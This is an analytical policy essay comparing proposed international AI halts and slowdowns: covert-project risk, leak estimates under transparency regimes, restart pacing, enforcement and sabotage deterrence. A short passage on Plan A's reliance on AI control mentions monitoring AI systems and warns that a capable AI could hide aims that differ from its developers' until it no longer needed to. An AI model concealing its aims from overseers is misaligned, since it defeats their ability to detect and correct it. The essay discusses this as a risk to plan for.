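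Suppose, as a simplified example, that the safety problem needs 5, 15 or 40 more years of work, with equal probability, and that the agreement has a constant 6.3% risk of breaking down each year. A halt with a fixed end after ten years gives researchers enough time in 24% of cases. A halt meant to last as long as necessary does so in 39%, which supports MIRI's case for preparing for a long one. But even that halt would rarely last 40 years if the problem needed that long.

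If permitting stronger AI systems halves all three times, the chance of finishing before a breakdown rises to 58%. Permitting them is then better than the open-ended halt, unless they carry more than about a one-in-three risk of catastrophe in the meantime.

Critics of Plan A dispute both assumptions. One argues that the tasks AI systems are good at, or will soon be good at, aren't the bottleneck in the most important safety research. If that is right, stronger assistants would save little time. The same critic doubts that dozens of companies would apply the best available safety techniques every time, for years, to systems that outperform top experts. MIRI's halt avoids that risk by banning such systems, but MIRI's researchers accept that the world would also forgo useful AI.

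Much of the disagreement therefore comes from different estimates of how likely a long halt is to break down. The co-author who put that risk at 35–40% within five years prefers Plan A mainly for this reason. If the risk were very low, they would consider a long halt about as good as Plan A and possibly better. They would still want to reach superintelligence eventually, probably within 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects would remain dangers throughout the halt.

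## How much each side must reveal

A covert project has to make its own progress under a halt, but in a slowdown it can also learn from the permitted projects. How much it learns depends partly on what the agreement requires them to reveal. But disclosure also makes research easier to inspect, and governments are likely to write better rules for a technology that outside experts can study.

The AI Futures Project has examined this trade-off in the most detail, in a transparency plan that accompanies *AI 2040*. The plan starts with three requirements. The United States and China must each be able to see how the other uses its compute, without relying on trust. Model weights must be safe from theft by a state. The public should keep its access to leading models, because people learn more about a model by using it than by reading its test results. These requirements leave open who may read the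 research (the code, training methods and experimental results), and the plan describes four possible answers.

### Who sees what, and what may leave the site

The group prefers total research transparency, under which almost everything an AI researcher can see would be public. Companies would train models and run experiments at special research sites, where American and Chinese auditors and devices would record the work. The weights, some of the training data and a few settings would go into a store that no person may view. Code, the AI systems' written reasoning and nearly everything else would go into a second store, from which anyone could request material. A public archive would keep a copy of whatever left the site. Outsiders could also rent chips at the sites and experiment on half-trained models, just as the company's own researchers do.

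To protect the weights, the plan would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and auction the right to use it. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the connection would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. That seems to assume enormous models or a thief who gets only a sliver of the connection. At the full rate, a model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take

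10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 12 days, and a model a hundred times larger would take about three years. The limit therefore works mainly by giving people time to notice a theft in the public archive.

Filtered transparency would put the researchers and their chips inside a guarded boundary, where auditors from both governments would see enough to judge whether the research was safe and within the rules. New models could leave for the data centres that serve customers, as could reports that both sides had approved and, where necessary, redacted. The researchers could also go home, and the group expects most leaks to come from them because they can memorise training methods.

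Algorithmic security would close that route by keeping researchers and auditors on site and forbidding them to communicate with anyone outside. Customers would still receive new models. Detailed reports would be too risky because someone could hide stolen data in the wording, so one of Plan A's co-authors imagines outsiders getting only an occasional yes-or-no signal. Governments would have to trust their auditors' judgement without being able to check it.

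Under the last option, a ban on large-scale research, developers would produce few new secrets. Inspectors would count chips and visit buildings but wouldn't need to read anyone's files. In *AI 2040*, the world spends about six months of 2029 under such a ban. MIRI's halt is similar but would require somewhat more disclosure, because it also restricts smaller-scale research, which means putting auditors inside companies and checking training code.

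### How much would leak

The transparency plan estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under each of the three regimes that allow research. A co-author of Plan A added the other figures below.

| Regime | Algorithms leaked | Weights protected | Total progress usable by covert projects | Safety-relevant information reaching the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 90% | 38% | 90% |
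| Filtered transparency | 47% | 99% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 99.9% | 7% | 0% |

The totals assume that half of all progress comes from better algorithms and data and half from more training compute. A covert project can gain from the first half by learning the methods. It can gain from the second half only by stealing the weights, which are the product of all that computing. So

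total = 0.5 × algorithms leaked + 0.5 × (1 − weights protected).

For total research transparency this gives 0.335 + 0.05, or about 38%. The same calculation gives 24% and 7% for the other two.

The co-author's post labels the first column as the fraction "defended", which must be a mistake. If 67% and 14% were the fractions kept secret, the totals would be about 22% under total transparency and 43% under algorithmic security, so the most secretive regime would leak the most. The transparency plan labels the same percentages as fractions leaked.

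Publishing almost everything would leak only 67% of algorithmic progress, because some of that progress consists of large datasets that would not be released. Filtered transparency would leak about 70% as much as publishing almost everything, so its guards and redactions would protect less than one might expect.

The 38% also averages very different outcomes, because a thief who gets a model's weights usually gets all of them. If 90% protection means a one-in-ten chance of theft, a covert project would get about 34% of the permitted projects' progress without a theft and about 84% with one.

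The group calls its leak estimates very rough, says its members are not security experts, and invites experts to make their own. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, consulted 20 specialists in AI and security. The specialists thought that even weak adversaries could often obtain secrets through people. Some of the most valuable ideas are so compact that they could leak in an overheard phone call.

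The RAND team defines five levels of protection. At the highest, researchers might live on site and face travel restrictions, and nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive areas. Preparing the buildings alone could take years. Even this level could plausibly stop only most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and the team thinks it may be infeasible to isolate ideas completely. The team gives no percentages, but its findings suggest that it would be hard to reduce leaks to 14% under an agreement signed in the next few years.

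Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more hopeful about partial protection. If each researcher knew only what their job required, one spy would learn less, and filtered transparency might leak less than the group's 47%. But AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so this restriction would also slow the permitted projects.

A leaked method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But if a covert project has these, the method will improve every later model the project trains, whereas a stolen model is a single advance that gradually goes out of date.

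### Leaks compared with the covert project's own research

These totals can serve as the leaked share L in the earlier formula for covert progress, s + L × g. Suppose the permitted projects advance at three-tenths of full speed, so that g is 0.3, and a covert project with 500,000 hidden chips has an s of 1/62. Under total research transparency, the covert project's yearly progress would be

0.016 + 0.38 × 0.3 ≈ 0.13 years of full-speed work.

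About 0.11 of this would come from leaks.

| Regime | Own research, per year | Leaks, per year | Total, per year | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 0.016 | 0.114 | 0.130 | 1.3 years |
| Filtered transparency | 0.016 | 0.072 | 0.088 | 0.9 years |
| Algorithmic security | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.4 years |
| Ban on large-scale research | 0.016 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.2 years |

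The permitted projects would make three years of progress in the same decade, so the covert project would fall further behind in each of the first three cases. But leaks would supply more than four-fifths of its progress under total or filtered transparency. Switching from total to filtered transparency would reduce its progress by about 0.042 years a year. To make up for that, its own research would have to go about 3.6 times faster. Under the power law used earlier, this would take about five times as many hidden chips, because speed grows more slowly than the number of chips. Under a ban, leaks would add nothing new, although the project could still use everything researchers published before the ban.

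Leaks matter less if the covert project is good at research. With the cautious s of 0.1, its yearly progress would be 0.21 under total transparency and 0.12 under algorithmic security. Leaks would supply only about half of its progress under total transparency, and even near-perfect secrecy would not halve its speed.

The parties can also reduce leaks by changing the kind of progress they permit. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's list of open questions, an author explains that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute doesn't. Plan A therefore expands compute deliberately and restricts algorithmic progress heavily. If four-fifths of permitted progress came from compute, the total leaked under full publication would be

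0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.10 ≈ 21%,

slightly less than under filtered transparency with an equal split. The scenario also steers companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of practice tasks or software designed for particular chips.

This approach makes guarding the weights more important, since they would contain most of the progress. If the chance of theft were 50% instead of 10%, the total leaked would rise from 21% to 53%. The approach also leaves the world with many more chips if the agreement collapses.

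### How openness helps regulators

Regulators in a slowdown have to decide which training methods are too dangerous, which capabilities to allow and when the evidence of safety is good enough. If research is secret, the best-informed experts work for the companies being regulated. Rival companies could check one another's claims if they shared information, but they would all still have an interest in looser rules. Publishing the research would let academics, nonprofits and foreign governments look for mistakes too.

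On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a researcher at METR described how hard it is to work without that openness. While preparing a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to explain in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish related to that risk. It could ask companies whether their models reasoned in a form that people couldn't read, but it couldn't ask them to describe their whole training process. A friend of the researcher compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of seeing the blueprints.

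The companies could also redact what they had shared, so for months only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence. When the group could talk to other experts, those experts raised many considerations it had missed. Auditors under filtered transparency would have more power to demand answers than METR did, so they would probably see more. But they would have the same difficulty discussing the evidence with outsiders.

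Publication also makes cheating at declared sites riskier. A company that disguised a prohibited training run might guess what a few overworked auditors would check, but it couldn't predict every analysis that outsiders might run on its logs. The same records would make it much harder for a company or government to train a model to secretly serve its interests.

The AI Futures Project also expects openness to weaken the incentive to race, because a company has less reason to develop a powerful but hard-to-monitor method if its competitors can copy it immediately. This is one of the less convincing arguments for publication. One reader of the project's launch post objected that being first would still be valuable. Another reported that a co-author, interviewed on a podcast, had found a related objection compelling: researchers like to publish, so letting them do so might encourage more discoveries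 than secrecy would. The co-author agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation.

Regulators might also fail to act on what they see. A third reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new dataset. Academics notice that the company's model seems smarter, but an American agency with 200 staff is busy with complaints about bias and environmental harm. By the time it raises the matter with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the method. This reader doubted that governments could slow progress by more than half in this way. The scenario illustrates a real weakness, because publication provides more evidence without adding officials who can act on it.

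*AI 2040* includes an example of how governments might settle a dispute. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it, and experts around the world quickly notice. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and bargain, and eventually both countries ban it. In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, a critic of the plan pointed out that the governments learn of their disagreement through openness but still settle it by bargaining power. Governments usually sign agreements partly to get a fairer or more predictable procedure. One of the plan's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure, and that even unstructured bargaining with full information would improve on the present situation.

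The example also shows a drawback of publication. Everyone, including anyone running a covert project, sees the method before the presidents can agree on a ban, and the ban then stops only those who obey it.

### Objections from companies, users and governments

Total research transparency would make many of the leading companies' most valuable trade secrets worthless, and the companies might have a legal claim to compensation. The Plan A co-author who made the estimates in the table acknowledges this drawback. One compromise would require companies to publish their methods as patents but let them charge competitors a fee for a fixed period. That could protect some of their income, but a covert project would be very unlikely to pay.

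Companies would also have less reason to pay for safety research if competitors could use the results for free. The co-author suggests large public subsidies, or temporarily letting a company that invents a safety technique release more capable models than its rivals. The second idea would reward safety work with permission to take more risk, so governments would need to be confident that the technique worked.

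Total transparency could also encourage "safety theatre", in which companies choose research that makes them look responsible and avoid research that might embarrass them. A developer might not test whether its model deceives people if it had to publish the results. Under filtered transparency, it could share bad results with a small group of auditors and other companies. Total transparency would also make this less of a problem in one way, because outsiders could rent chips and run the tests themselves. But they would need money and expertise, and might not know which weaknesses the developer already suspected.

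Openness about computing could also compromise the privacy of people who use AI. The same critic of Plan A calculated from its proposals that the world could devote only 100,000 H100-equivalents to services that definitely keep no records. A further 100 million could run services with a weaker guarantee, and up to 100 billion could run services with none. If most work and politics came to depend on AI, governments with access to the data centres could monitor almost everything. In the AI Futures Project's reply, an author wrote that the plan would still work with far more private use, and that surveillance would be a greater danger in most of the alternatives. Rules can protect users' conversations and still require companies to publish how they train their models, so negotiators could ask for both.

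The political objection is probably the hardest to overcome. The METR researcher who would welcome total transparency thinks it would require the United States to give up much of its lead over China, and expects a more limited system of outside auditors. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing AI. An American president who agreed to publish the leading companies' methods would have to explain why China should get them for nothing, especially after Trump refused in September to open up American work.

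Choussat and Khoja defend whole-lab inspection on the grounds that rivals can steal most secrets anyway, and this argument also applies here. Employees move between companies, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. Spies can bribe or threaten employees, break into networks or tamper with equipment before it arrives. Choussat and Khoja argue that if one country raced ahead, its secrets would leak quickly enough for its rival to match its algorithms.

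The RAND team thinks that most leading developers may already take many of the precautions in its two lowest security levels, but those levels are not designed to stop a determined state. Openness under an agreement would therefore give away only what a rival would not otherwise have stolen, which may be little.

But this is a better argument for inspection than for publication. Inspectors would give secrets to a government that might have stolen them anyway, whereas publication would also give them to criminals and countries with weak spy services. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post worried that new techniques could make existing models with public weights dangerous. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise a similar concern about improvements that developers make after the main stage of training. These are often cheap, so a small team could apply them to a public model without training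 its own.

### Covert projects or poor regulation

The AI Futures Project argues that parties should favour secrecy if they worry more about covert projects, and openness if they worry more about poor regulation. The group considers poor regulation the greater danger and recommends total research transparency.

The paper's estimates allow a test of this rule. One co-author put the risk from covert projects under Plan A at about 20%. On the crude assumption that this risk is proportional to the covert project's progress, filtered transparency would reduce it to about 13.5% and algorithmic security to about 6%. Filtered transparency would be the better choice only if hiding more than half of the safety-relevant information from the public added less than about 6.5 percentage points to the risk of an equally bad regulatory failure.

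METR's difficulties suggest that the added risk could easily be larger than that, so the group's preference is reasonable given its own numbers. If the risk from covert projects were 50%, the same switch would remove about 16 points, and the case for secrecy would be much stronger. Real risks probably don't rise in proportion to progress. A covert project years behind may pose little danger, but if the project had nearly caught up, even a small leak could matter greatly.

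The rule also assumes that secrecy protects the parties from each other, but under filtered transparency, American and Chinese auditors would both see the research. Their governments are also the most likely to have large hidden stocks of chips. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, the reader who wanted the strictest secrecy argued that researchers might discover a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and proposed restricting AI research as governments restrict nuclear weapons knowledge. Another participant replied that if each government had people in the other's companies, both would learn the method and could use it secretly. Filtered transparency is more useful against third countries and private groups, which have fewer chips.

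The benefit of filtering also depends on how fast the permitted projects advance. If they advanced at a tenth of full speed instead of three-tenths, switching from total to filtered transparency would prevent only a third as much leakage each year. Parties that allow only very slow progress can therefore be more open, and parties to a halt have almost no new methods to hide.

Governments can publish a secret method later but can't make a published one secret again. This is a reason to start with filtered transparency while hidden chips remain a serious worry, and to publish more as inspectors account for those chips. The two sides could begin by releasing test results and evidence of compliance, while withholding methods that would make existing models more capable with little compute. Deciding what to withhold would be difficult, because many of the improvements that need the least compute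 come from the later stages of training, where developers also shape how a model behaves and whose instructions it follows. Keeping those methods secret would hide some of the information the public most needs.

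## When and how fast development resumes

The parties to a halt eventually have to decide whether anyone may build stronger systems again. They need to settle what conditions must be met first, how fast development should go, and whether the gains should come from more chips or better methods. Two governments could agree that it is safe to restart and still disagree about the pace.

### What has to be true first

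MIRI's draft would keep the halt in place until AI development no longer threatened a catastrophe. It leaves the exact conditions open, but Scher and colleagues suggest several signs that development could safely resume. Researchers would have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably share human aims, and experts would agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would have strong controls against misuse, and an internationally monitored project would be ready to continue development cautiously. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power first.

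A halt makes it difficult to build that record. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure, so success with weaker models would be limited evidence. Their draft agreement lets officials authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations, but someone would eventually have to apply the methods to a stronger system without being sure that they still worked.

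In Plan A's scenario, development halts for about six months in 2029 and resumes in January 2030, once the governments trust that nobody can steal model weights. The two countries then set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they halt development again, with AI at about the level of top human experts, while people and AI systems work on alignment. According to Rodriguez and Cox, this second halt can continue indefinitely if the alignment work doesn't succeed. Plan A therefore has a condition much like MIRI's, but applies it to the step from expert-level AI to superintelligence.

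Until then, Plan A relies on control. AI systems would work in guarded data centres, where other companies' AI systems would monitor them and people would investigate anything suspicious. A system with bad aims could then do little damage. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's launch post, an author said that if control failed before AI reached expert level, the parties would have to stop at a lower level where control still worked. But they might not notice the failure in time. Kokotajlo warns that a capable system could realise its aims differ from its developers' and hide this until it no longer needed to.

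The governments could also struggle to agree on whether anyone can steal the weights, and the AI Futures Project says its plan depends to some extent on their eventually agreeing. If Chinese spies had found a way to copy an American model, China would have an incentive to agree that American defences were good enough. The United States would learn more about its defences by hiring experts to attack its own data centres than from China's agreement.

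The AI Futures Project lists other possible triggers for ending Plan S, its indefinite halt, including reliable lie detectors, computer emulations of human brains and enhanced human intelligence. Lie detectors would rule out covert projects, so the parties could restart slowly without fearing a hidden rival. One author thinks lie detectors are about two-thirds likely to arrive in a world that pauses at expert-level AI, and about 95% likely with superintelligence. Under a halt at today's level, researchers would have to develop them with less help from AI.

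Enhancing human intelligence could take much longer. One proposal in the same discussion was to raise the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations, which an author considered almost impossible within 30 years. At the breakdown risk used earlier, an agreement would probably not last that long. A few enhanced researchers might appear sooner, but the author pointed out that they could also build superintelligence faster.

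### The slowest pace that keeps the permitted projects ahead

In the earlier formula, a covert project makes s + L × g years of full-speed progress each year, while the permitted projects make g. The permitted projects increase their lead if g is greater than s + L × g, or

g(1 − L) > s.

The left side is the permitted progress that the covert project can't obtain, and the right side is the progress it makes on its own. Dividing s by 1 − L gives the slowest pace of permitted development at which the covert project doesn't gain on the permitted projects.

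| Covert project's own research | 7% leaks | 24% leaks | 38% leaks | 84% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 chips, best guess (s = 0.016) | 1.7% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 1.5 million chips, best guess (s = 0.038) | 4.1% | 5.1% | 6.2% | 24% |
| Cautious assumption (s = 0.1) | 11% | 13% | 16% | 63% |

The entries are percentages of full speed. The 7%, 24% and 38% leaks are the estimates for algorithmic security, filtered transparency and total research transparency. The 84% leak is roughly what a covert project would get if companies published their research and someone also stole the weights.

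If the covert project has 500,000 chips and the best guess about its speed is right, the permitted projects could restart very slowly and still stay ahead. With public research, they would stay ahead at 2.6% of full speed, a pace at which one year of full-speed work takes 38 years. Spreading that work over ten years would mean running at 10% of full speed, which is easily enough.

Under the cautious assumption, the same ten-year slowdown fails in every column. If a thief also took the weights, the permitted projects would have to run at 63% of full speed and would finish the year's work in about 19 months, so they would barely slow down. If banned but published methods push the leaked share to 100%, no pace is fast enough.

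A halt before the restart makes the condition harder to meet, because the covert project keeps working through it. If the halt lasts h years and development then continues for T years, the permitted projects finish ahead only if

g(1 − L) > s × (1 + h ÷ T).

A six-month halt followed by ten years of development raises the minimum pace by 5%. A five-year halt followed by five years of development doubles it, which under the cautious assumption with public research would mean a rise from 16% to 32% of full speed.

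The permitted projects don't have to meet the condition every year, because they can build up a lead and then stop. Suppose that over five years, with public research, they make as much progress as they would in nine months at full speed, and then pause as in Plan A. A covert project with 500,000 chips that started level with them would, on the best guess, be about four and a half months behind at that point, and would need 24 years to catch up unless it stole their best model.

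### Why the parties can't simply go faster

The need for safety work also limits how fast development can proceed. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, perhaps to repeat a training run with a different design. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in a decade. He thinks a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy, human-level AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person.

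Suppose the parties want to spread one year of full-speed progress over at least ten years, which limits them to 10% of full speed. If there are 500,000 hidden chips and research is public, the best guess is that any pace between 2.6% and 10% would also keep them ahead of a covert project. Under the cautious assumption, they would need a pace of at least 16%, or 11% with near-perfect secrecy, so no pace would both keep them ahead and leave enough time for safety.

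They would do better to look for hidden chips before restarting. Under the power law used earlier, finding half of them would cut s by about 40%. That would lower the 16% minimum to about 9% and make a ten-year schedule possible again.

A faster pace also gives a covert project more to copy each year. With public research and 500,000 hidden chips, raising the permitted pace from 10% to 30% of full speed would increase the covert project's yearly progress from 0.054 to 0.13 years. The covert project would fall further behind the permitted projects but reach any given capability sooner. If the main worry is that a rival state will take the lead, the growing gap matters most. But a covert project could also lose control of its AI or help someone build a biological weapon while it was still behind.

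Ending a halt could set off an unplanned burst of progress. One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post expected companies to spend the halt making existing models cheaper and building better tools, while academics saved up unpublished research. If training methods improved 1.44-fold a year, the rate used earlier for a halt with a research ban, a training run after five years would get about six times as much from the same compute. The parties could allow for this by first limiting runs to about a sixth of the compute they permitted before the halt.

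### More chips or better methods

Plan A would get most of its permitted progress from more compute. A covert project gains no computing power when companies build more chips, although it may try to steal the resulting model. But if companies publish a method that is ten times as efficient, every unmonitored chip can do the work of ten. Governments also can't recall a published method if the new systems prove too dangerous, whereas they can switch off chips.

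Growth through compute is also easier to regulate than growth through new methods. Plan A would use tradable permits to limit the construction of new computing capacity, so governments could adjust the pace by changing how much capacity they permit, and inspectors can count that capacity. Officials would have to judge thousands of experiments to restrain new methods. Plan A accepts some continued algorithmic progress, partly because alignment research is likely to produce it as a side effect.

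The reader who wanted the strictest secrecy raised the main objection, which is that researchers may discover a much more efficient method anyway. Another reader pointed out that such a breakthrough would have a larger effect after years of growth through compute, because the world would have far more chips to use it on. A third thought a small laboratory was unlikely to make such a discovery, estimating that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. This reader gave no calculation, but the estimate broadly fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the most important past improvements helped large training runs most.

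The AI Futures Project doesn't know how much governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting large experiments. It says they might have to limit total compute if this worked poorly. One reader feared that regulators could at best halve algorithmic progress. If so, and if algorithms normally supply half of all progress, development would continue at 25% of full speed or more even without new chips. A year of full-speed work would then take at most four years, much less than the decade Plan A aims for.

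Cutting research compute could slow development further. Kokotajlo suggests that governments could require companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research. In the scenario, about half of all compute goes to research, so this would be a 2.5-fold cut. Under the power law, that would roughly halve the speed of progress. Slowing progress to a tenth of full speed this way would take about a 19-fold cut, from 100 million research chips to around 5 million.

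One commenter on the launch post prefers this approach and calls it Plan A*. Governments would heavily restrict the chip supply and let algorithms improve slowly, which the commenter thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The AI Futures Project agrees that limiting compute would be easier to enforce than its own plan. Limiting compute would also leave fewer chips for a race if the agreement collapsed.

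But if all permitted progress came from algorithms, more of it would leak. With public research, 67% would leak, compared with 21% if four-fifths of progress came from compute. To stay ahead of a covert project with 500,000 chips, the permitted projects would have to run at about 5% of full speed instead of 2%, or 30% instead of 13% under the cautious assumption. Plan A* would therefore work better with filtered research than with full publication.

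### A supervised shadow project

All these minimum speeds depend on s, which nobody has measured. Under a halt, governments would know less each year about what a covert project might have achieved. MIRI discusses one response, a closely supervised "shadow" project that would use only as many chips as the parties thought a covert project might have. Its progress would show roughly how far a covert project could have got.

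A few years might show whether the cautious assumption was far too pessimistic. In two years, the shadow project would make about 12 days of full-speed progress if the best guess for 500,000 chips was right, and about ten weeks if s was 0.1. The parties could use the result to decide how long they can safely stay halted and how fast they need to restart.

The estimate would still be rough. The parties would have to guess how many chips to give the shadow project, and one team might miss a discovery that a luckier team would make. Several teams would give a better idea of the range of possible outcomes but would cost more and create more dangerous research to guard. If a covert project of the same size obtained all of the shadow project's results, it could advance up to twice as fast.

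The MIRI researcher who described the idea is undecided about it. Sometimes it seems to the researcher like asking "the good guys" to "chase a ghost off of a cliff", since the shadow project could itself build the system that the halt is meant to prevent. At other times it seems more like hiring people to break into a computer network to find its weaknesses. The researcher adds that if international supervision made such development safe, the world probably wouldn't need a halt.

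A safer version would stop well short of the danger level. Researchers could also start from an old model and measure how long they took, using few chips, to match a current one. However, they would probably move faster than a covert project that had to find new methods, because they would already know which methods had worked.

### Who decides

Under MIRI's draft, an Executive Council would decide when to lift the restrictions. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could change the rules only by consensus, so either government alone could keep the halt in place. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve in writing every training run above 10²² FLOP.

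The same rule could prevent the parties from tightening the halt. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both Council members approved it. If a new method made runs of 10²⁴ FLOP dangerous, either government could restore the old limit after 30 days by withholding its approval.

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check its work. The United States and China would raise the capability ceiling together, while most other countries would follow the rules without a real vote. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. This contact could help settle small disputes early, but a serious quarrel between the two governments would still make it hard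 for them to agree on the next ceiling.

The risk from a deadlock depends on how close development is to dangerous AI when it halts. Two years of failed talks would give a covert project the same 12 days or ten weeks of progress as the shadow project above. Even ten weeks may be tolerable if dangerous systems are a year of full-speed work away, but it is most of the work needed if they are three months away.

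A government with a successful covert project would also benefit from delay. It could veto a restart using the same safety arguments as an honest government, and the other side might not be able to tell the difference. One AI Futures Project author imagined talks still going on in 2040 while a covert project with 100,000 chips came within a few years of automating AI research, but wasn't sure how likely this was. Negotiators could make such a veto less attractive by requiring extra inspections in both countries whenever either one blocked a restart.

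## Enforcement, and what happens if the agreement collapses

A pause can fail in two ways that need different preparations. If the other parties discover a covert project, they have to stop it while keeping the agreement alive. If the agreement collapses, the main danger is how fast everyone can race to develop AI with the chips they built during the pause. Sanctions and inspections can help against a covert project, but they don't limit a legal stock of chips that has grown a hundredfold.

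### Stopping a covert project

Under MIRI's draft agreement, credible evidence of a violation would lead to a challenge inspection within 24 hours. Governments would then start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, move on to cyberattacks that disrupt the offending project, and in extreme cases seize, disable or destroy its hardware.

A MIRI researcher expects leaders who fear extinction to enforce these rules far more aggressively than ordinary arms control agreements. In what the researcher calls "verification at gunpoint", these leaders would tell a suspect government to prove that it wasn't doing dangerous work or lose the means to do it, even at the risk of military retaliation.

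A small country might believe such a threat, but carrying out the last step against the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, James Fearon argues that even a state with huge advantages from advanced AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The United States and China probably also have the most chips to hide, so the parties would most need the harshest measures against the two countries least likely to believe them.

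Trying the measures one at a time also uses up the time available to respond. On the cautious estimate of its speed, a covert project would need five years to finish work that would take six months at full speed and make it dangerous. If inspectors find the project after three years, a year of talks and a year of sanctions would use up the remaining two. The parties could save time by agreeing beforehand what evidence justifies each measure. They could also start with steps that are quick to reverse, such as cutting power to the suspected building while inspectors search it.

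Enforcement can deter a violator in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the project unlikely to succeed, for example by keeping chips away from it. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty if the violator is caught. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 points and thinks a covert project has a 10% chance of winning. The project is then worth 10 points to it. If it expects to be punished in the other 90% of cases, the penalty has to exceed 11 points to deter it. If better chip tracking cuts the chance of success to 2%, a penalty of just over 2 points is enough. Governments don't calculate this neatly, but the example shows why denial is valuable when the only credible penalties are mild.

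### Countries that stay outside

A country that never signs could use the pause to catch up. Under MIRI's proposal, the coalition would offer such countries access to its computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and would help poorer members pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and members would refuse to import their AI services.

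The ban on chip exports is the main means of enforcement. A country without large numbers of advanced chips could not train a leading model in a reasonable time, and the chips it already had would wear out. But the ban works only if the countries that make chips or already own many of them take part. MIRI proposes pressing reluctant countries with trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans.

Researchers could still move abroad, so the draft would forbid members' citizens and companies from funding, teaching, equipping or publishing banned research anywhere in the world. Those who ignored the ban would risk arrest. The draft would also fund safer research jobs for former AI developers, which would make these developers more expensive for an outside government to hire.

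MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how other countries can respond to a dangerous programme, but the examples are mixed. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The sabotage of Iran's programme is a better example of denial, but it had to be repeated.

A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its AI clusters, and the other members could still act against it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. A major power that had decided to race would probably ignore the 12-month requirement, so the rule would mainly give the other members clear grounds to respond quickly.

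### Sabotage without a treaty

If verification is too weak to support an agreement, states might restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang described this idea in 2025 as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

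Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI. They could secretly corrupt its training runs or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that sabotage is easy enough that the major powers already face this threat. Supporters want governments to prepare openly for sabotage and tell rivals which actions would bring which response. No country could then expect to reach superintelligence alone, so each would have a reason to develop AI on terms the others could tolerate.

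MAIM doesn't require inspectors inside a rival's companies, so it is a natural fallback. But the threshold for an attack is unclear. AI systems improve gradually, without an unmistakable event like a missile launch, and a training run that one government considers ordinary business could look to another like a bid for dominance. Governments that attacked at every such sign would be in constant conflict, but if they waited for certainty, they might act too late.

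Detection is also uncertain, because a state must rely on spies to learn how capable a rival's secret models are. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may attack.

The victim also has to work out who attacked it. A missile strike on a data centre would be obvious and could start a war. The source of a cyberattack may stay hidden, which makes such attacks hard to deter by threatening retaliation. The victim could instead protect itself by hardening or concealing its facilities, as Mueller notes. But concealment would worsen the rival's intelligence and increase its fears.

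MAIM would be less dangerous alongside an agreement, even a limited one. With an agreed limit on training runs, both sides would know which runs were prohibited, and inspectors could check a suspicion before anyone acted on it. Without a limit and inspections, MAIM is more useful as a warning about what an unrestrained race might provoke than as a way of managing one. Sabotage also only delays the attacked state, because it keeps its researchers and probably copies of its models.

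### Why a delayed race could be faster

If the agreement collapses, governments and companies could suddenly use all the chips it had allowed, without limits. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls the chips built during a slowdown "dry tinder", because they would make an intelligence explosion faster once it began.

Davidson's target is Plan A. In its scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson takes each tenfold increase to make the explosion about five times faster. If the explosion would have taken a year with the compute of 2030, the calculation is:

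| Year of collapse | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Time the explosion takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 5² = 25 | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 5⁴ = 625 | 14 hours |

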